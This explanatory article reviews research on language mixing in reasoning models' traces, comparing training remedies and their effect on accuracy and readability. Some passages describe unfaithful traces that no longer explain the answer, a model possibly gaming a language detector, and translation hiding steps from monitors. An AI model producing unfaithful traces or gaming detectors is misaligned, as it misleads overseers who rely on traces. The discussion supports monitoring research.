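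The analysis defines a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as any sequence in which the cross-entropy loss on the training examples never rises. It does not model any particular algorithm.

1. **Reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift.** The proof gradually replaces the starting model with one that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the trace people would be least likely to write. The reward never falls, while the drift grows without limit.
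2. **Fine-tuning has a finite limit.** The training examples lie at a fixed distance from human language, and the model cannot become worse at predicting them than it was at the start. Together, these facts bound the drift.
3. **Limiting drift limits reward.** For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher maximum reward. The best possible model always gives the most likely answer, but people sometimes give others. Ruling those out completely makes the drift infinite, so a model with finite drift can always earn a little more by drifting further.

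Sullivan and Koller stress that the first theorem shows only what reinforcement learning permits. The proof gives no reason to think that GRPO would find such strange traces.

A KL penalty restores a finite limit on drift. If the reward ranges from 0 to 1, Korbak's formula implies that the best penalised model keeps at least a fraction *e*^(−1/β) of each response's probability under the reference, so its drift can exceed the reference's by at most 1/β nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, that limit is 1,000 nats, and the model can drift up to 1,000 more each time the reference is replaced.

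Sullivan and Koller tested part of the theory on three small models, each trained on grade-school problems by reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning. They measured how often other models could guess the final answer from part of a trace. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. They think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems, since much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

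The results fit Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. But the fine-tuned models had imitated the dataset's own worked solutions, whose style may have been familiar to the models guessing the answers. Sullivan and Koller did not measure language mixing or test the third theorem.

### Does mixing count as drift?

Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, because bilingual people also switch languages. A trace that alternates between English and Chinese may be fairly probable under *P*_human, even if the user cannot read it.

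A model can also have low drift by their definition and still produce many unreadable traces. The definition measures how well the model covers what people write, whereas GRPO's penalty measures how far the model's own responses depart from the reference. If half of a model's responses match the human distribution exactly and the other half are in an unreadable mixture of languages, its drift is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Even if 99% of its responses were unreadable and the rest still matched, its drift would be at most 4.6 nats.

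High drift does not imply mixing either. A model can reason only in the user's language and still have high drift because it is almost certain of its answers. If people give a wrong answer 5% of the time and the model does so once in a million, this difference alone adds about 0.5 nats of drift. Making the model still more certain increases the drift without changing its traces. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it still counts as language drift, because a trace that used to lead to one answer now leads to another.

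This makes the third theorem a poor explanation for why models lose accuracy when they have to stay in one language. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it may explain the loss DeepSeek-AI observed with its language reward. But the theorem allows a model to combine any trace with any answer. A model could write every trace in Ukrainian and still give the best answer every time, so a rule against mixing languages would not lower its accuracy. Real models lose accuracy because they reason less well in some languages, which the theorem does not account for.

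That freedom to combine traces and answers could let a model get around the KL penalty. Suppose the reference writes a readable Chinese trace and then gives the right answer one time in five. If a trained model could work out the answer internally, it could keep writing the same kind of trace and change only the answer. This would raise the KL divergence by ln 5, or 1.6 nats, less than a fifth of the increase from switching to English in the earlier example. The trace would be as readable as before but would no longer explain the answer. Such shallow compliance is hypothetical, but a low KL divergence would not rule it out.

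## The remedies compared, and the case for allowing mixed reasoning

Most experiments tested one remedy at a time, each with different models and languages, so their results don't show which works best. Two papers compare several approaches under the same conditions, but neither covers all four remedies, and each introduces a method that performed best in its own comparison. Developers can also let the model reason in any language and control only the language of the answer.

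### Fine-tuning and language rewards side by side

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared Progressive Code-Switching with other methods on Qwen3 models of two sizes, in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Their main score counts a response only if the answer is correct and at least 90% of the lines are in the target language. The table shows this joint score on MMATH, along with accuracy and the share of lines in the target language, all averaged over the five languages. The first two methods steer the Qwen3 models without further training.

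| Method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Lines in target language | Joint score | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Lines in target language | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| Reasoning opened with "Okay" in the target language | 25.7% | 93.3% | 20.1% | 24.8% | 94.9% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 20.6% | 82.9% | 6.9% | 25.0% | 88.9% | 16.6% |
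| Accuracy-only reinforcement learning | 32.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Whole-response bonus | 26.8% | 93.3% | 20.2% | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker | 35.2% | 86.4% | 23.4% | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Progressive Code-Switching | 33.0% | 97.5% | 32.3% | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

Accuracy and the share of lines can each mislead when used alone, and even when used together. For the larger model, training on correct answers only gave the highest accuracy but almost never produced a correct solution in the user's language. The whole-response bonus gave the highest share of lines, but accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower than with Progressive Code-Switching. The smaller M-Thinker had the highest accuracy in its column, but a third of its correct responses failed the language requirement, as one would expect if it had learned to write mixed text that its detector missed.

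The joint score also has a drawback, because it gives a correct solution in English no more credit than a wrong one in Thai. That is reasonable if the user needs to read the working, but not if they only want the answer.

Progressive Code-Switching had the best joint score at both model sizes, but its lead over the simple bonus was 12 points with the smaller model and 7 with the larger. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, which are easier, the lead fell from 22 points to 3. The simple bonus may therefore be enough for larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

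Progressive Code-Switching also had different starting data from the other trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. But the version with a continuous reward did only slightly better than the bonus, which suggests that the rising threshold matters more than the starting data. Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose training runs stopped at 4,096 tokens, acknowledge that they tested only small models and did not try traces of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

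The bonus may also have lowered accuracy in English. The larger model solved 39.8% of the English MMATH problems after training with the bonus, compared with 46.1% after accuracy-only training and 45.0% with Progressive Code-Switching. Huang and colleagues saw no such loss in English when they rewarded German reasoning.

Small differences in MMATH scores mean little. The benchmark has 374 problems, but a language's score is the average of four subsets, one of which has only 15. Each of those 15 problems counts for 1.7 points of the score, about 20 times as much as a problem in the largest subset.

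### Prompting, rewards and hints

Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for LANG, their method of giving the model part of a worked solution and gradually withdrawing it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over all the languages tested. PolyMath gives harder problems more weight. Here a response counts toward the joint score only if its answer is correct and a detector assigns it to the language of the question.

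| Method | MMATH accuracy | MMATH joint score | PolyMath accuracy | PolyMath joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.8% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Instruction to use the target language | 21.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Reasoning opened with a restatement of the question | 22.7% | 20.1% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 23.6% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a language reward | 28.9% | 3.3% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
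| Reinforcement learning with a language reward | 26.7% | 26.3% | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| LANG | 29.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Prompting can work surprisingly well, but some prompts lower accuracy more than others. The direct instruction lowered accuracy by about 2 points on MMATH and 5 on PolyMath, which is more than a third of the model's PolyMath score. Restating the question lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on MMATH and 0.2 points on PolyMath. Fan and colleagues also write that restating the question lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMATH by 11.3%, but their detailed results show a change from 15.7% to 15.6%.

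The model trained without a language reward gave most of its correct MMATH answers in the wrong language, but mostly used the right language on PolyMath. A model's language consistency on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its consistency elsewhere.

LANG improved on the language reward by 2.3 points on MMATH. Fan and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1%, but this is the mean of four models' relative gains, and most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's joint score was 6.5% with the language reward and 11.5% with LANG, a relative gain of 77%. The three Qwen models had relative gains of 5% to 9%. Llama had scored 10.5% before training, so its gain came mostly from avoiding the damage that the language reward had caused.

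Fan and colleagues also conclude that LANG does not depend heavily on the quality of its translated training data. But with data translated by NLLB, an older translation model, LANG's MMATH score fell from 28.6% to 25.1%, below the 26.3% for the language reward without hints. A developer working in a language with poor machine translation might therefore gain nothing from the hints.

### The four remedies in one table

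Neither comparison tests filtering or a KL penalty on its own. LANG set its KL coefficient to zero, and nearly all of its correct answers were still in the right language, so a model with a strong language reward can do this without the penalty. The table combines these results with those from earlier experiments.

| Remedy | Stage | Data needed | Measured effect | Accuracy cost | Main weakness |
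|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | During reinforcement learning | Problems with checkable answers in the target language, and a language detector | Raised Ukrainian from 0.3% to 81.6% of words, and target-language lines on MMATH from 7% to 98% (8 billion parameters) | From almost nothing to about 15 points, depending on the model, language and reward | Reinforces any text that the detector accepts |
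| Fine-tuning on readable traces | Before reinforcement learning | Readable traces, from a few hundred to tens of thousands per language | Raised Greek traces from 0% to about 98%; the habit survived one reinforcement learning run, but similar habits vanished in another | Unclear; the Greek model lost 7 points, about as much as changing the random seed could cause | Later training on correct answers can undo it |
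| Filtering | Before a round of fine-tuning | Many sampled responses per prompt, and a test for mixing | **No direct evidence** | **No direct evidence** | Removes hard problems and keeps whatever mixing the test misses |
| KL penalty | During reinforcement learning | None beyond the reference model | **No direct evidence** on language mixing | **No direct evidence** for a penalty strong enough to prevent mixing | Barely penalises one permanent switch of language |

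The lack of evidence for filtering is the most surprising gap, since so many developers use it. Even Wang and colleagues' study of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models included no unfiltered version for comparison.

The remedies complement one another. A cold start teaches the model to produce reasoning traces in the target language, which later training can reinforce, and a language reward keeps that training from eliminating them. When Fan and colleagues removed the cold start from LANG but kept its language reward, average performance fell by 3%.

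### Reasoning in English, answering in Korean

All of these methods treat English reasoning about a Korean question as a fault, but *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) presents it as a design choice. The paper describes LuckyStar 111B, a model that the AI company Cohere and the Korean firm LG CNS built to query business databases and answer in Korean or English.

In early fine-tuning experiments with Korean prompts, the model solved 69.3% of the 2024 AIME problems when it reasoned in English and 50.9% when it reasoned in Korean. On MATH500 the figures were 93.6% and 85.6%. The developers first tried to close the gap by translating 30% of their English traces into Korean and having 30 annotators review samples. This helped little. They then used rejection sampling to collect English traces with Korean answers for 20,000 Korean prompts, and added the verified examples to the fine-tuning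 data.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the English-reasoning scores, 69.3% and 93.6%, are the same as the finished model's scores on the Korean versions of the two tests. If the English-reasoning scores come from the finished model, part of the gap reflects its additional training.

During reinforcement learning, the model began to answer Korean questions in English as well. The developers therefore subtracted 0.5 from the reward when another language model classified the final answer as being in the wrong language. The share of answers in the wrong language fell from 12.2% before reinforcement learning to 3.3% after 100 steps and 0.8% after 200. The published results include no matching run without the penalty, so they do not show how much of the fall the penalty caused.

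A penalty like this should reduce accuracy very little. By the time the model starts its final answer, it has done the hard work in English and only has to report the result. Under the break-even rule for language rewards, answering in English would be worthwhile only if it raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A reward for Korean reasoning, by contrast, changes how the model solves the whole problem.

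### How much a stronger language helps

Wang and colleagues' script experiment tests the same idea without retraining. At each step of the reasoning, they blocked every token outside the permitted script, such as Latin or Han (Chinese characters). Once the reasoning ended, the model could write its answer in any script. The table shows average accuracy on logic puzzles for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

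| Prompt language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Reasoning in Latin script helped in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the Hindi puzzles when it reasoned in Latin script and 3% when it reasoned in Devanagari. But restricting models to the prompt's own script caused a severe loss only in Hindi. In Arabic and Japanese, they did about as well as with no restriction.

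The results support reasoning in a strong language more than they support mixing. For Hindi prompts, Latin script alone gave 59%, while allowing both Latin and Devanagari gave 49%. Arabic prompts were an exception, where combining Arabic and Han scripts averaged 50%, better than any single script. Most of that advantage came from one model, which reached 81% with the combination and no more than 49% with any one script.

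Some of the gain may come from the models finishing more often. Without restrictions, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to reach a final answer on about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, and each failure counted as wrong. This can't explain the whole gain, because the 32-billion-parameter model almost always finished and still improved from 39% to 60%. The restriction also controls only the script, so "Latin" could include Hindi spelled in Latin letters.

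The benefit may be much smaller for stronger models. The full DeepSeek-R1 solved 88% to 100% of the Hindi puzzles at every difficulty level with no restriction, so it had little to gain. Better training can also narrow the gap, as Progressive Code-Switching did for both Qwen3 models. The accuracy argument for English reasoning is therefore weaker than it appears from the Korean figures alone.

### Keeping key terms in the user's language

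Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, argue that a model reasoning entirely in English often mistranslates Korean questions, especially culture-specific ones, and drifts off topic as the errors accumulate. They told Qwen3-32B to reason mostly in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They then fine-tuned other models on the traces in which Korean made up between 5% and 20% of the characters.

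| Model | Test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Korean language and culture | 50.3% | 40.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics | 48.1% | 25.6% | 55.8% |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean language and culture | 66.2% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mathematics | 60.5% | 31.8% | 57.4% |

On Korean language and culture, both models scored highest with mixed traces, as expected from Son and colleagues' argument. In mathematics, mixed traces did much better than Korean ones but had no consistent advantage over English ones. If the test had 129 problems, as the scores suggest, Gemma solved ten more with mixed traces than with English ones, and Kanana solved four fewer.

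The method did not protect Korean knowledge in every case. After Son and colleagues trained their largest model on their final set of mixed traces, its score fell from 84.0% to 78.9% on the culture test and from 76.6% to 70.9% on another test of Korean knowledge. They describe the losses across all their models as marginal, at less than two points, but this model lost more than five points on each test. The same training raised its score on the Korean AIME from 16.7% to 66.7%, so a developer might still consider the training worthwhile.

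Traces written in different languages can also differ in their reasoning. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, controlled for this by starting from a single set of correct English traces for about 7,200 grade-school problems. They translated one copy into the target language and made another that kept the English but put names and key terms in the target language. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two 4-billion-parameter models on each version. These are Qwen's results on the harder of two test sets.

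| Language | English traces | Translated traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 35.2% | 25.6% | 40.8% |
| Chinese | 44.4% | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| German | 32.0% | 32.4% | 34.8% |

Across both models, both difficulty levels and all three languages, five of 36 comparisons showed a clear difference. In all five, Qwen did worse with translated traces, by 6.0 to 15.2 points. About two such differences would be likely by chance, but chance differences would not usually all go in the same direction. No comparison between mixed and English traces showed a clear difference. Gemma showed no clear differences, though its scores on the harder problems were so low that the test could easily have missed one.

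On the harder problems, the model trained on mixed traces mostly stopped mixing languages and wrote only 1% to 2% of its reasoning in the target language, so a Korean user would have seen almost pure English. In German, however, training on translated traces did not measurably reduce Qwen's accuracy on these problems, and about 75% of the words in its reasoning were German. Allowing English there would have made the reasoning harder for a German reader to follow without making the answers more accurate.

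### Who needs to read the trace

The value of a readable trace depends on the reader. A Korean student who wants to learn a method needs the steps in Korean, so a correct answer with English reasoning is of limited use. An office worker who asks for last month's sales may care only about the number, and could check it by reading the database query.

A monitor may need the reasoning to be in a different language from the user's. If a company's safety reviewers read English but not Thai, rewarding Thai reasoning makes their work harder. English reasoning with a Thai answer would suit them better, but both the reviewers and the user might be unable to follow a trace that mixes English, Chinese and Thai. Automated monitors can read many languages, but we don't yet know whether they miss more in mixed traces.

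The kind of mixing also affects how easily a reviewer can follow the reasoning. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that at least 92.5% of the sentences in traces from s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning, were entirely in English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English. An English-speaking reviewer could follow much of this, and the quotation shows which words the model was interpreting. With Russian questions, s1 more often switched languages for whole sentences, which is harder to follow for a reader who knows only one of the languages.

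### Would translating the trace afterwards do?

A developer could let the model reason in English and translate the trace when somebody asks to see it. The translation would not affect the answer, and the developer would pay only for the translations people request.

The evidence from Kwon and colleagues is encouraging but comes from an easy case. They told the translating model to reproduce every step and never to correct one. GPT-4o then checked a selection of the translated and mixed versions, including all those whose equations differed noticeably from the original, and found nothing added or left out in at least 98.8% of the selection. These were short solutions to school problems, and Kwon and colleagues had already discarded any whose final answer was wrong or had changed.

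Long traces give a translator more chances to go wrong. If 1.2% of short translations add or omit something, and such errors are equally likely in every part of a trace, the translation of a trace 40 times as long would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one. Long traces also contain more false starts and corrections, which a translator may tidy away, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found with Greek.

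A tidy summary might serve a student better than the original trace, but it could remove steps a monitor needs to see, such as one in which the model considers cheating or notices that it has made a mistake. Monitors should therefore have the original as well as the translation. Researchers could test for this loss by inserting known errors into long traces, translating them, and comparing how many errors readers find in the originals and in the translations.

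Translation also can't supply reasoning that the model never wrote down. A model trained to reason in Korean can leave out steps too, so this limitation doesn't favor either approach.
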